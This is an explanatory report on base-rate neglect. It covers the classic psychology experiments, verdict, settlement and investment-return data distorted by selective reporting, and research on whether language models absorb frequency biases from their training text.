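# Base-rate neglect in language model estimates of legal and financial outcomes

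## What base-rate neglect means for a claim or an investment

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how often something happens in general when the details of a particular case are known. Psychologists described it in people in the 1970s, and it now matters when people ask chatbots for legal and financial estimates. Someone hurt in a car crash might describe what happened and ask what the claim is worth, or someone with savings might ask what a fund or start-up will return. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text by predicting the next word in a very large body of writing. It can give a figure for almost any such question, but that figure may not resemble what happens to most people in the same position.

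### What a good answer contains

For the injury claim, a good answer would give the chance of recovering nothing, a typical amount, a range that holds most outcomes, and the group of cases behind these figures. This defined group is the reference class, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurs, or how amounts are distributed, within it. The figures mean little without the reference class, since $20,000 may be typical for minor car accidents but far too low for a spinal injury.

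Choosing the reference class takes judgment, because no formula settles it. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) used the example of a publisher guessing the sales of a new book. The class of all hardcover novels is large and has solid statistics, but the books in it vary widely. The same author's earlier books are more similar to the new one, but there are few of them, and the new book's sales may fall outside their range. Books on the same topic might be the best compromise. An injury claimant faces the same trade-off between all injury suits in the country and the few nearly identical ones in the same county. In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, the psychologist Gigerenzer recalled driving to an HIV test and wondering which base rate applied to a man who belonged to several groups with different rates.

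Once a class is chosen, the details of the case should move the estimate away from the class average, but only as far as such details have been shown to predict outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky suggested a procedure for this, which they had not tested systematically. It is to pick the class, estimate its distribution, make an intuitive guess about the case, judge how predictable such outcomes are, and move the guess back towards the average, further when outcomes are less predictable. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is the class average plus *r* times the difference between the guess and the average, where *r* runs from 0 for pure luck to 1 for perfect predictability. Suppose funds of some type return 7% a year on average, and the intuitive guess from one fund's record is 25%. If past records predict future ones only weakly, with *r* at 0.2, the forecast should be 10.6%.

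The word "average" needs care with legal awards and start-up returns because they can have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large values account for much of the total and pull the mean far above the median. If four of ten claims pay nothing, five pay $20,000 each and one pays $1 million, the mean is $110,000 and the median is $20,000. The mean matters to an investor who can buy a share in hundreds of such claims, but a person with only one claim mostly needs to know that the median is $20,000 and that four in ten claims pay nothing.

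Forecasters judge an answer like this by its calibration and its sharpness. In Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues' *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, a method is calibrated if events to which it gives probability *p* happen with frequency *p*. Similarly, its 90% ranges should contain the outcome nine times in ten. Sharpness is how narrow or decisive a forecast is, whether or not it is right. A forecaster can be calibrated without being very sharp. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated a weather forecaster who ignores the day's conditions and always issues the long-run distribution. On a standard check of calibration, this forecaster did as well as an ideal one who used everything knowable that day, but the first forecaster's ranges were about 40% wider. A lawyer who tells every client "one in five" may likewise be calibrated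 over a career without helping a client who has an unusually strong case.

Calibrated hedging means expressing as much doubt, in numbers or words, as a model's record on such questions warrants. "Every case is different, so consult a lawyer" is not calibrated if the chatbot adds it to every reply.

A model can produce an estimate in three ways, and a single reply may mix them. It can reproduce patterns in its training text, giving the kind of figure that tends to follow similar stories. It can reason, adding up medical bills and lost wages and adjusting for fault. Or it can look up data, if it has a search tool or a database. Kahneman and Tversky described an error in reasoning about building projects that also applies here. Each possible delay is unlikely, so the planner expects none, although the chance of at least one is substantial. Similarly, a claim that depends on four independent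 conditions, such as fault, causation, insurance cover and a sympathetic jury, each with an 80% chance, meets all four only 41% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to ask how similar projects usually turn out. A model can ask the same kind of question, but without looking up data it must take the answer from its training text or from what the user has supplied.

### One claim, worked through

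Suppose that 20% of claims of a certain type succeed, and that a favourable fact, say an independent witness, appears in 60% of winning claims and 30% of losing ones. What is the chance that a claimant with such a witness will win?

Take 100 claims. Twenty win, and 12 of those have the witness. Eighty lose, and 24 of those have one too. So 36 claims have a witness and 12 of the 36 win, which is one in three. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result in terms of odds:

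posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (20/80) × (60/30) = 1/2

Odds of one to two equal a probability of one in three. The prior odds express the base rate, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favors winning. Here the ratio is two, because the fact in evidence is twice as common among winners as among losers.

The witness favours winning by two to one, so someone who ignores the base rate puts the chance of winning at two in three. The witness actually raises the chance from 20% to 33%, and most claims with a witness still fail. If a win pays $50,000, the claim is worth about $16,700 on average before costs, but the mistaken estimate values it at $33,300. A claimant relying on that estimate could turn down a $25,000 settlement offer that is more than the claim is worth.

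### The experiments behind the term

People readily make this mistake, at least in the laboratory. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of "Tom W.", who was orderly, unsociable and fond of corny puns, and asked them to rank nine fields by the likelihood that Tom was studying them. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education, although another group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The rankings closely followed Tom's resemblance to the typical student of each field, with a correlation of 0.97. The students relied on the sketch even though they had little trust in the type of personality test it came from, which by their median guess would pick the right field 23% of the time.

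In a second experiment, Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rate explicitly. They told some subjects that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given man is an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the second group, but the subjects' average estimates were 50% and 55%. When they learned nothing about a man, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. When they read a sketch written to be uninformative (thirty, married, able, well liked), the median answer was 50% in both groups. So the subjects knew the base rate and could use it, but neglected it when given even a worthless description.

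Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, argued that people ignore base rates because they think they are irrelevant. In the best-known problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% Green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says the cab in a hit-and-run was Green. The correct probability that it was Green is 41%. Across three studies with 147 subjects, the median answer was 80%, which is just the witness's accuracy. Bar-Hillel then kept the numbers but changed the story to one about two pumps. One pump had caused 85% of past breakdowns, and an imperfect test implicated the other. The base rate now looked like a fact about the particular pump, and the median answer was 40%. The effect was uneven, as the median was 60% over all seven problems that tried to make the two kinds of information seem equally relevant. Still, the explanation fits legal practice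 rather well. Bar-Hillel noted that courts often refuse base-rate evidence as irrelevant to the dispute, sometimes for sound reasons and sometimes through the same fallacy. The journal version, *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), defines the error as ignoring base rates in favour of details about the case when one should combine the two.

Researchers dispute how general the error is. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when they have learned them from experience or when the problem states them as counts. The original data give this some support, since the small shift from 50% to 55% was statistically significant. Gigerenzer reported that people reached the exact Bayesian answer about half the time when problems used whole numbers of cases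 instead of percentages. Koehler also objected to the Bayesian standard because few real decisions meet the assumptions of a textbook Bayes problem, and real base rates are often ambiguous or unstable. Thomsen and Borgida, in *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), found Koehler persuasive but thought the case overstated, and defended both the laboratory work and the Bayesian standard. In a reply, *Issues for the next generation of base rate research* (1996), Koehler said the commentators agreed that simple conclusions about a general fallacy are not appropriate. It would therefore be rash to assume that people always neglect base rates and that language models must have learned to do so from them.

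### Three errors that can give the same answer

Of the replies to Koehler, Funder's (1996) *Base rates, stereotypes, and judgmental accuracy* matters most for legal and financial estimates. In the standard experiment, the researcher supplies the base rate, and it is true by definition. It "might as well come from God", as Funder put it. Outside the laboratory, people bring their own beliefs about a group, and those can be wrong. Funder pointed out that stereotype researchers criticize people for relying too much on beliefs about groups, while base-rate researchers criticize them for relying on such beliefs too little. Both criticisms can be fair, because a belief about a group improves a judgment when it is accurate and harms it when it is not.

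A distorted base rate is a wrong belief about the base rate, which is a different fault from neglecting a base rate one knows. A forecaster with neither fault can still be miscalibrated in other ways, such as by overrating a piece of evidence. For the claimant with the witness, any of these faults can raise the estimate from the correct one in three to two in three.

| Fault | Success rate in the calculation | Supposed likelihood ratio of the witness | Estimate |
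|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2 | 1 in 3 |
| Neglect of a known base rate | 50%, in effect, despite knowing it is 20% | 2 | 2 in 3 |
| Distorted base rate | 50%, sincerely believed | 2 | 2 in 3 |
| Overrated evidence | 20% | 8 | 2 in 3 |

The same wrong estimate can come from neglecting the base rate or from believing a distorted one, so the estimate alone cannot show which fault caused it, and the remedies differ. Supplying the true rate of 20% should correct a distorted base rate, but it won't help a forecaster who already knew the rate and ignored it. Advice to "pay more attention to base rates" may help with neglect, but is useless or worse where the believed rate is wrong. One can also ask for the success rate without giving any details of the case, much as Kahneman and Tversky asked their subjects about a man they knew nothing about. A forecaster who neglects the base rate will say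 20%, while one with a distorted base rate will say 50%. Other faults need separate checks because, for instance, a forecaster can give a good central estimate with a range that is too narrow.

Papers on language models do not always distinguish base-rate neglect from distortion. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts base-rate errors among biases of judgment. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) uses "base rate neglect" for a family of problems that includes training text whose frequencies do not match the world's. Under the definitions in this report, that last problem is distortion, and it could lead a model to wrong answers even if the model weighed its evidence flawlessly.

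The worry about famous verdicts is also mainly about distortion. In *Availability*, a separate paper from the same year as Tom W., Tversky and Kahneman (1973) argued that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Ease of recall usually tracks real frequency, but other things affect it as well. Press coverage could easily be one of them because of reporting selection, the tendency of some outcomes, usually large or surprising ones, to attract more writing than others. A reader who has seen a dozen reports of multimillion-dollar verdicts and none of a dismissed claim may reason correctly from a success rate that is far too high. Extending this to language models is an inference, since the availability experiments tested people. If it holds, the error is in the choice of reference class, because the user asks about claims like theirs and the model's figure comes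 from claims that somebody thought worth writing about.

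## Real awards and returns compared with what gets reported

For cases that reach trial, researchers can compare the claims people write about with ordinary ones. The best national figures for the United States come from *Civil Bench and Jury Trials in State Courts, 2005* (Langton and Cohen, 2008), a Justice Department survey of state courts, where most civil litigation takes place. The survey used records from 156 counties to estimate the results of tort, contract and property trials in 2005 (a tort is a wrong, such as negligence, that causes injury or loss). Plaintiffs won 56% of the tort and contract trials. The median award to a winner was $28,000, and 62% of winners received $50,000 or less.

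The 14,170 winners were awarded about $6 billion in total, a mean of roughly $420,000, which is fifteen times the median. Only 4.4% of winners received more than $1 million, but they must have taken over half of the money, because the other awards would total about $2.5 billion even if each had been at the top of its size band. The largest award was $172 million, against a retailer that had denied meal breaks to its staff in California. About 116,000 employees were entitled to a share, so an equal split would have given each of them less than $1,500 before legal fees.

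These amounts leave out plaintiffs who lost. Among all plaintiffs who went to trial, about 60% received $10,000 or less, and about 2.5% won more than $1 million.

Results also varied a great deal by type of case, and plaintiffs lost most trials in the types of injury case known for large awards. Plaintiffs won 64% of motor vehicle trials, where the median award was $15,000. They won 23% of medical malpractice trials, with a median of $400,000, and 20% of non-asbestos product liability trials, with a median of $500,000.

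The survey is old, and its amounts are in 2005 dollars, but its trend figures for the 75 most populous counties are still useful. After inflation, the median jury award there fell from $72,000 in 1992 to $43,000 in 2005, while the median more than doubled in malpractice cases and rose almost fivefold in product liability cases. Anyone who followed only those two kinds of cases would have thought that awards in general were rising sharply. The National Center for State Courts' *Trial Trends and Implications for the Civil Justice System* similarly notes that media reports tend to focus on large awards, although juries typically award modest sums.

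### Cases that end without a trial

Trials made up only about 3% of the cases that state courts closed in 2005, so a trial win rate describes few claimants. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) studied a random sample of 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in state and federal courts in 12 states. Plaintiffs lost 44% of them, won 22% and settled 34%. They won a third of the cases that did not settle, far below the 56% in the trial survey. Much of the gap probably comes from how outcomes were defined, since Lera and colleagues counted any dismissal that ended a case as a loss, even one on procedural grounds. They counted a settlement only where the court record identified one, so a plaintiff who accepted a private payment and then dropped the suit might appear among the losers.

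Other researchers have found much higher settlement rates. Eisenberg and Lanvers (2009), in *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?*, studied about 3,300 federal cases in Pennsylvania and Georgia. They explained that the rate depends on whether settlement means success for the plaintiff or any end to the case without a final ruling. Their overall estimate, as cited by Lera and colleagues, was about two-thirds, with wide variation between types of case. Barkai and Kent, in *Let's Stop Spreading Rumors About Settlement and Litigation*, tested the common claim that 95% of cases settle against 4,000 docket sheets in Hawaii. They found a rate of 88% for torts but closer to 50% for most other civil cases. The tort figure is more relevant to someone hurt in a car crash, and it implies that the usual outcome is a negotiated payment.

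The size of that payment is much harder to find out. Langton and Cohen note that the parties may not report settlement terms to the court, or may keep them out of public view. New York is one of the few exceptions. Lawyers there who work for a share of the recovery file a closing statement at the end of each case, listing the amount of any settlement or judgment, the lawyer's fee and the expenses. Klerman (2017) used these statements in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* to study how often clients abandon, settle or win claims, and found a settlement rate well above earlier estimates.

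### Why trials are a poor guide to other claims

Tried cases usually do not resemble settled ones, so researchers cannot simply use verdicts to estimate what settled claims were worth. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) explains why. Suppose that a claim would bring $100,000 if it succeeded and that a trial would cost each side $10,000. If the plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 70% and the defendant puts it at 40%, the plaintiff will accept no less than $60,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $50,000, so they go to trial. If their estimates are 55% and 45%, any payment between $45,000 and $55,000 suits both of them better than a trial.

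Large disagreements of this kind are most likely in close cases. Both sides can usually recognise a very strong or very weak claim, so they settle it or the plaintiff drops it. The cases that reach trial are therefore unusually uncertain, and in the simplest version of the model plaintiffs win about half of them, however strong claims are in general.

According to Lera and colleagues, later work supports the selection effect but not the 50% win rate. Win rates in the 2005 survey also fit that reading, ranging from about 16% in trials over false arrest or imprisonment to 89% in mortgage foreclosures. Other theorists have argued that cases fail to settle because one side knows something the other does not, and Shavell (1996) showed that such a model allows any win rate at trial. The value of settled claims is therefore hard to infer from trial results, even with complete data on trials.

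The Oregon State Bar describes a study of 2,054 California cases from 2002 to 2005 that compared each trial result with the last settlement offer. Plaintiffs did worse at trial in 61% of cases, which cost them $43,000 on average. Defendants did worse in only 24%, but it cost them $1.1 million on average. Most plaintiffs would have been better off settling, but on these figures their less frequent, larger gains outweighed their many small losses.

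### What magazines and newspapers cover

Cases are selected for trial, and press coverage then adds a further layer of selection. Bailis and MacCoun (1996), in *Estimating Liability Risks With the Media as Your Guide*, collected 249 articles that mentioned tort litigation in *Time*, *Newsweek*, *Fortune*, *Forbes* and *Business Week* between 1980 and 1990. They recorded the type of case, whether it went to trial, who won and how much, and compared these with the best court data they could find. MacCoun (2005), in *Media Reporting of Jury Verdicts*, reprinted the main figures. The win rate and awards in the middle column below are for tort trials in state courts in 1992.

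| | Court records | Magazine articles |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle cases | 60% of tort filings | 2% |
| Product liability cases | 4% of tort filings | 49% |
| Medical malpractice cases | 7% of tort filings | 25% |
| Plaintiff wins at trial | 50% | 85% |
| Mean award | $408,000 | $5,861,000 |
| Median award | $51,000 | $1,750,000 |

The median award in the magazines was 34 times the median in the courts. The magazines covered disproportionately many product and malpractice cases, where awards are larger, but this cannot explain most of the difference. In the other court data MacCoun lists, from 1970 to 1993, the median for those two types of case was never above $318,000, less than a fifth of the magazine figure. The mix of cases also makes the 85% win rate more striking, because plaintiffs win product and malpractice trials less often than other tort trials. MacCoun cites later studies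 that found similar distortion in coverage of airbag litigation and employment discrimination suits.

Bailis and MacCoun started with articles, so they could not tell which features of a case had attracted the coverage. Garber and Bower (1999), in *Newspaper Coverage of Automotive Product Liability Verdicts*, started with 351 verdicts from 1983 to 1996 in injury suits against car makers, then searched dozens of newspapers for articles about each one. They found articles about 38 of the 92 verdicts for plaintiffs, but only 9 of the 259 verdicts for manufacturers. They found articles about 10 of the 16 plaintiff verdicts that included punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant.

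Plaintiffs won 38 of the 47 verdicts in this sample that received coverage, or 81%. Garber and Bower cite court data from six California counties suggesting that the true rate for comparable cases was closer to 37%. Their main source, a trade newsletter for lawyers, had the opposite bias. Plaintiffs won only 21% of the verdicts it reported, which Garber and Bower thought was too low. The newsletter relied on lawyers to send in results, and defence lawyers had more reason to advertise their wins there because potential clients at the car companies read it.

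The amount of an award affected newspaper coverage less than one might expect. Garber and Bower estimated that raising an award from $5 million to $45 million, with no punitive damages, would raise the chance of an article in a given newspaper from 1.5% to 4.5%. If both awards were partly punitive, the chance would rise from 7.5% to 18%. Location mattered more. For an otherwise average verdict, the chance was about 0.5% in a distant paper and 13% in one published where the trial took place. Because coverage depends on many things besides the amount, no single discount could be applied to the awards newspapers report to estimate a typical award.

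Garber and Bower searched for articles from about a week before each verdict to a week after. Articles that early can give only the jury's figure, which a judge may later reduce or an appeal court may overturn. Langton and Cohen's official statistics subtract the plaintiff's share of the blame and apply any legal caps, but they also leave out what happened after the trial. Defendants gave notice of appeal in 12% of the trials that plaintiffs won.

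MacCoun came to think that journalists' preference for interesting cases was enough to explain this pattern of coverage. Extreme cases are interesting, and because an award cannot be less than zero but has no upper limit, the only extreme awards are very large ones. Only a winning plaintiff can receive such an award, and product and malpractice suits produce more of them, so the press will over-report plaintiff wins and those types of suit even if no one intends to mislead. People often blame politics instead, saying that large companies want limits on lawsuits or that reporters enjoy exposing those companies, and MacCoun once leaned towards a political explanation too. MacCoun also pointed out that some readers may want to know about the extremes, and a company's risk manager does have good reason to ask how bad a verdict could be. But someone with an ordinary claim who relies on the same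 reports is likely to misjudge what it is worth.

### Reports that count only the largest verdicts

Much current writing about jury awards draws on reports that deliberately exclude ordinary verdicts. Marathon Strategies (2026), a communications and research firm, counts "nuclear" verdicts, defined as jury awards of at least $10 million against companies. It found nearly 200 in 2025, up 40.7% from the year before and totaling more than $25.6 billion, for an average of around $130 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform's *ILR 2024 Nuclear Verdicts Study* (2024) applies the same threshold to injury and death cases and covers 1,288 verdicts from 2013 to 2022. Risk & Insurance's *Nuclear Verdicts Surge With Median Award Near $24M in 2023* reports a median of $21.1 million and a mean of $88.9 million for those verdicts.

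A median calculated this way cannot fall below $10 million, which is more than 350 times the median award in the 2005 survey. The counts may be accurate and still be useless for estimating an ordinary claim, because they leave out trials that ended in a small award or none. More verdicts also exceed a fixed threshold each year as prices rise, even if juries award no more in real terms.

The business lobby behind the Chamber study wants to curb large awards, and its critics also have a position to defend. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Nuclear Fizzle* calls the $10 million threshold arbitrary and accuses the Chamber of skewing its data. Whoever is right about the trend, trade publications spread these figures widely. Insurance Journal's *Nuclear Verdicts Go Boom, Increase 40.7% in 2025* (2026) repeated Marathon's count and total within days and noted that four of the verdicts exceeded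 $1 billion. Such coverage can produce a great deal of text about fewer than 200 verdicts, while almost nothing is written about the thousands of smaller results from the same year.

### Stocks and funds

Investment returns have a similar shape, since a shareholder can lose no more than the purchase price but can gain many times that. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?*, Bessembinder (2018) calculated lifetime returns for US common stocks listed at any time since 1926. Four out of seven returned less than one-month Treasury bills, which are loans to the US government. The best-performing 4% of companies accounted for the stock market's entire net gain over those bills.

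A fund that held the whole market still did well because it owned the few big winners along with everything else. The market's historical average may be a reasonable starting point for estimating an index fund's return, but it is a poor guide to the typical return on one company's shares.

Financial data are far more complete than settlement data, but they also tend to omit failures. Fund companies close or merge funds that do badly, so a database that lists only the funds still operating overstates average returns, an error called survivorship bias. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, found that it added only 0.07 percentage points a year to average returns in one-year samples but about one point a year in samples longer than 15 years. At 6% a year, $10,000 grows to about $32,000 in 20 years, and with an extra percentage point a year it grows to about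 $38,700.

Stock records have had the same kind of gap. Shumway (1997) found in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data* that the standard research database of US share prices lacked correct final returns for most stocks that exchanges had removed since 1962 because of bankruptcy or similar trouble. The missing losses were large.

Advertising filters the results further, because fund companies choose what to promote. *Truth in Mutual Fund Advertising* (Jain and Wu, 2000) examined stock funds advertised in *Barron's* or *Money* magazine. The funds had beaten their benchmarks before the advertisements appeared, but not afterwards. Readers of the advertisements would have seen real returns that were selected once the results were known. Start-ups are harder to track, because private companies seldom have to publish their results and investors are more likely to announce a successful sale than a write-off.

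### What the public record leaves out

Most legal cases settle, and the settlement amounts are the largest gap in the data on legal claims. Courts also have no record of injured people who never sued, including those who took an insurer's first offer. Even a published verdict does not show how much the defendant eventually paid, or what the plaintiff kept after legal fees and medical debts. MacCoun noted that the court statistics that do exist are always out of date and cannot be used to combine the effects of the type of case, the place and the injury, as an estimate for one person requires. For investments, the missing information is mainly about private companies and their investors.

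Researchers can test an estimate of a claim's worth only against verdicts, the few settlements that become public, or private files from a law firm or insurer. Verdicts are the easiest to obtain, but they come from the 3% or so of cases that reach trial. A forecaster who predicted every verdict correctly could still mislead a typical client, whose case will probably settle for an undisclosed amount.

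## How unrepresentative text could distort an estimate

A language model learns about verdicts and investment returns mainly from what people have written about them, so selective coverage could distort its estimates. Websites repeat the most striking stories, and developers collect that text for training. When a user describes a claim, the model may then give the kind of figure that accompanied similar descriptions in the text. No published study appears to have traced this full sequence for legal or financial estimates. However, the effect of selection on the text follows from arithmetic, and researchers have tested whether models absorb such effects in other subjects.

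### The arithmetic of selective reporting

Let *p(x)* be the share of real cases that end in outcome *x*, and let *w(x)* be the average amount of text that people write about such a case. The share of the text that concerns outcome *x* is then

*q(x)* = *p(x)w(x)* / Σ *p(x)w(x)*

where the sum runs over all outcomes and makes the shares add up to one. If *w* is the same for every outcome, the text matches reality. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes a similar point about a coin toss. If an observer always reports the result, the reports reflect how often the coin lands on heads, but they may not if the observer sometimes stays silent.

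In an invented example, plaintiffs win 30% of claims, and people are five times as likely to report a win as a loss. There will then be 150 reports of wins for every 70 reports of losses, so 68% of the reported cases are wins. In odds form, this is 30/70 × 5 = 150/70, which has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reporting ratio in place of the likelihood ratio. A reader who knows the ratio can divide the reported odds by five and recover the true rate, but a reader who thinks wins are only twice as likely to be reported will still estimate a win rate of 52%.

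Selection has a larger effect on amounts. Suppose that awards follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Let the median be $30,000 and the standard deviation of the natural logarithms, σ, be 1.5. About two-thirds of awards then fall between $6,700 and $134,000. The mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), or about $92,000.

If coverage is proportional to award size, a $300,000 award gets ten times as much coverage as a $30,000 award. Multiplying a lognormal curve by *x* and rescaling it gives another lognormal curve with the same σ and a median exp(σ²) times as high. Here that factor is about 9.5, so the median reported award is about $285,000. That is three times the true mean and higher than the awards 93% of winners receive.

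Coverage might well rise more slowly than this. Garber and Bower estimated that an award nine times as large, with no punitive damages, would be three times as likely to get a newspaper article, which is consistent with coverage being proportional to the square root of the award. If coverage is proportional to *x* to the power *k*, the median rises by a factor of exp(*k*σ²).

| Coverage in the illustration | Median reported award | Mean reported award | Real awards below the reported median |
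|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all awards | $30,000 | $92,000 | 50% |
| Proportional to the square root of the award | $92,000 | $285,000 | 77% |
| Proportional to the award | $285,000 | $877,000 | 93% |

The illustration probably understates the distortion, because the same reporting habits distort more when the tail is heavier. The mean here is three times the median, but it was eight times the median in the court data that Bailis and MacCoun compared with magazine articles. If those awards were lognormal, square-root coverage would multiply the median by 8 and proportional coverage by 64. The median in the magazines was actually 34 times the median in the court data, although part of that difference came from the magazines' preference for certain types of case.

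The two distortions also compound. If 70% of claimants lose, the median claimant receives nothing. But if wins get five times the coverage of losses, and coverage among wins is proportional to the size of the award, the claimant in the median reported case receives about $112,000.

For a language model, *w* also depends on repetition. Scholten and colleagues cite an estimate that only 33% of online news articles are original content. Developers remove many duplicates before training, but rewritten versions of the same story are harder to detect, so one enormous verdict may appear in the training text many times. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) warns that survivorship bias in financial text can bias a model toward certain companies.

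Selection may also affect how much doubt a model expresses. Scholten and colleagues point out that most people who answer questions on online forums think they know the answer. Training text from these forums therefore contains many confident replies and few admissions of ignorance, even on questions that most readers could not answer.

### Why a model need not copy its text

A model will not necessarily estimate $285,000 for the typical award in the example, because training text also includes official statistics, professional guidance and warnings such as MacCoun's about headline verdicts. A single sentence giving the median award in car-crash trials is more informative about ordinary cases than many articles about extraordinary ones.

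To predict the next word well, a model has to learn that large amounts follow "record verdict" and that much smaller ones follow "the median award was", so it need not pool all the figures in its training text into one distribution. It could therefore learn both an accurate base rate and a distorted one, and its answer could depend on which kind of text the question resembles. An injured person's account of a crash reads more like a news story or a law firm's advertisement than like a statistical table, which might lead the model to give larger figures, though this is a conjecture.

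A model that reasons through a problem before answering could also correct its first estimate. It can take into account that most claims settle, or that newspapers favour large awards, and lower the figure. It would still need a fair estimate of how selective the text was to determine whether to divide by two or by five.

The form of the question also affects accuracy. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested models' estimates of how people behave, either by asking for individual responses many times and adding them up or by asking once for the whole distribution. The stated distributions tended to be more accurate. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a similar gap with opinion surveys. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025), probabilities read directly from the models'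 next-word predictions were less accurate than random numbers, while those that non-reasoning models gave when asked were more accurate than treating every outcome as equally likely. If this holds for legal claims, a user would learn more by asking how results are spread across similar claims than by asking for a single figure.

### Do models follow the frequencies in text?

Linguists and computer scientists call the mismatch between text and the world reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) pointed out that texts rarely state common facts and concentrate on unusual ones, as Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) recount in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) repeats the standard example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe". Shwartz and Choi (2020) repeated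 the 2013 experiments on early language models and found that the models overestimated rare events and actions.

Early models were also better at telling possible events from impossible ones than at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models on 1,215 pairs of sentences. The models almost always gave a higher probability to "The teacher bought the laptop" than to "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent in preferring "The nanny tutored the boy" to "The boy tutored the nanny", which, like a $10 million award for a minor injury, is unlikely but possible.

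These studies do not show whether a model's errors match the errors in its own training text. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) examined that question in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* by comparing models' predictions with both their training text and real-world data. They gave ten models 955 variants of the phrase "I live in" and recorded the probability that each of 127 countries would come next. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave Canada nine times the probability it gave Pakistan, although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

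To measure such shortfalls, Schwöbel and colleagues took every country whose real share of English speakers, *p*, was more than three times the model's probability, *m*, and added up *p* log(*p/m*). A score of zero means no country fell that far short. GPT-NeoX scored 0.46 against the real populations, but only 0.08 against the number of times its training text mentioned each country. The training text also scored 0.46 against the populations. So the model underestimated countries about as much as its text underrepresented them, and its probabilities were quite close to the text's. Larger models did not do noticeably better.

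The proposed mechanism predicts this pattern, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Schwöbel and colleagues note that they found a correlation and did not establish its cause by experiment. Also, the prompt "I live in" measures how a model continues a sentence, not how it estimates a population. A model could complete the sentence in proportion to where online writers live and still answer correctly when asked how many English speakers live in Pakistan.

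### When larger models escape the bias

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they tested larger models on the colours of 521 objects. "Green banana" is more common in books than "yellow banana", presumably because writers rarely mention a banana's colour when it is yellow, and the small model RoBERTa gave green as the colour of most bananas. Choosing the colour word that appeared most often beside an object's name in Google's collection of books gave the right answer for 36% of the objects, and the best small models did about as well. An earlier study, *The World of an Octopus* (2021), also found that small models' colour judgments were closer to text than to human perception.

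Google's largest PaLM model, however, got 65% right after seeing five examples. For objects with one typical colour, a colour writers have least reason to mention, the largest GPT-3 model reached 82%, compared with 44% for the word counts. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, the correlation of its answers with human judgments rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while their correlation with the word counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

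Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues suggest that large models may use more than adjacent words, perhaps by remembering longer passages that describe an object or by learning how writers use words like "most". A writer may mention one green banana in a story, but is unlikely to write that most bananas are green. Legal text offers similar clues, since an article about a $50 million verdict seldom claims that most plaintiffs win that much. However, the study's word counts came from books, so they only approximate those in the models' training text.

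Larger models and more data do not always make up for information missing from text. In a study of models that connect images with text, Kamath and colleagues found that captions seldom state where objects are, how many there are, what is absent, or what happens before and after. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in one collection of two billion contained useful information about spatial relations. Using larger models or more captions of the same kind did not solve the problem, but using captions written under instructions to include the missing details helped.

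Kamath and colleagues also explain that colour is easier because "black" means much the same thing for shoes and horses, so a model can learn it in one place and apply it in another. Scenes described as "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. Scale therefore seems to help when the text contains the relevant fact in some usable form. A larger model may well learn the published median for motor vehicle trials, but it cannot learn the amounts of confidential settlements that nobody wrote down.

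### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The country and colour studies used models that are now several generations old. Newer tests suggest that word frequency still influences models, but less so in stronger ones. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, examined four families of open models and found that each stores the overall frequency of words in a simple form in its final layer. They write the probability of the next word as approximately proportional to

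*f*(word)^λ × *L*(word)

where *f* is the word's frequency in the training text, *L* is the support it gets from the context, and λ is the weight on frequency. At λ = 1 frequency has its full weight, and at λ = 0 it has none.

The weight on word frequency was higher after a vague opening such as "In this world, we can find the" than after "In the Louvre, we can find the". It fell as a passage supplied more coherent information and stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words. Larger models generally relied on frequency less, and so did reasoning models compared with the models they were built from. This is a Bayesian pattern, in which a model relies more on its prior when it has little evidence. However, the prior here covers single words and punctuation, most often commas, full stops and articles, so relying on it would not by itself lead a model to predict a large verdict.

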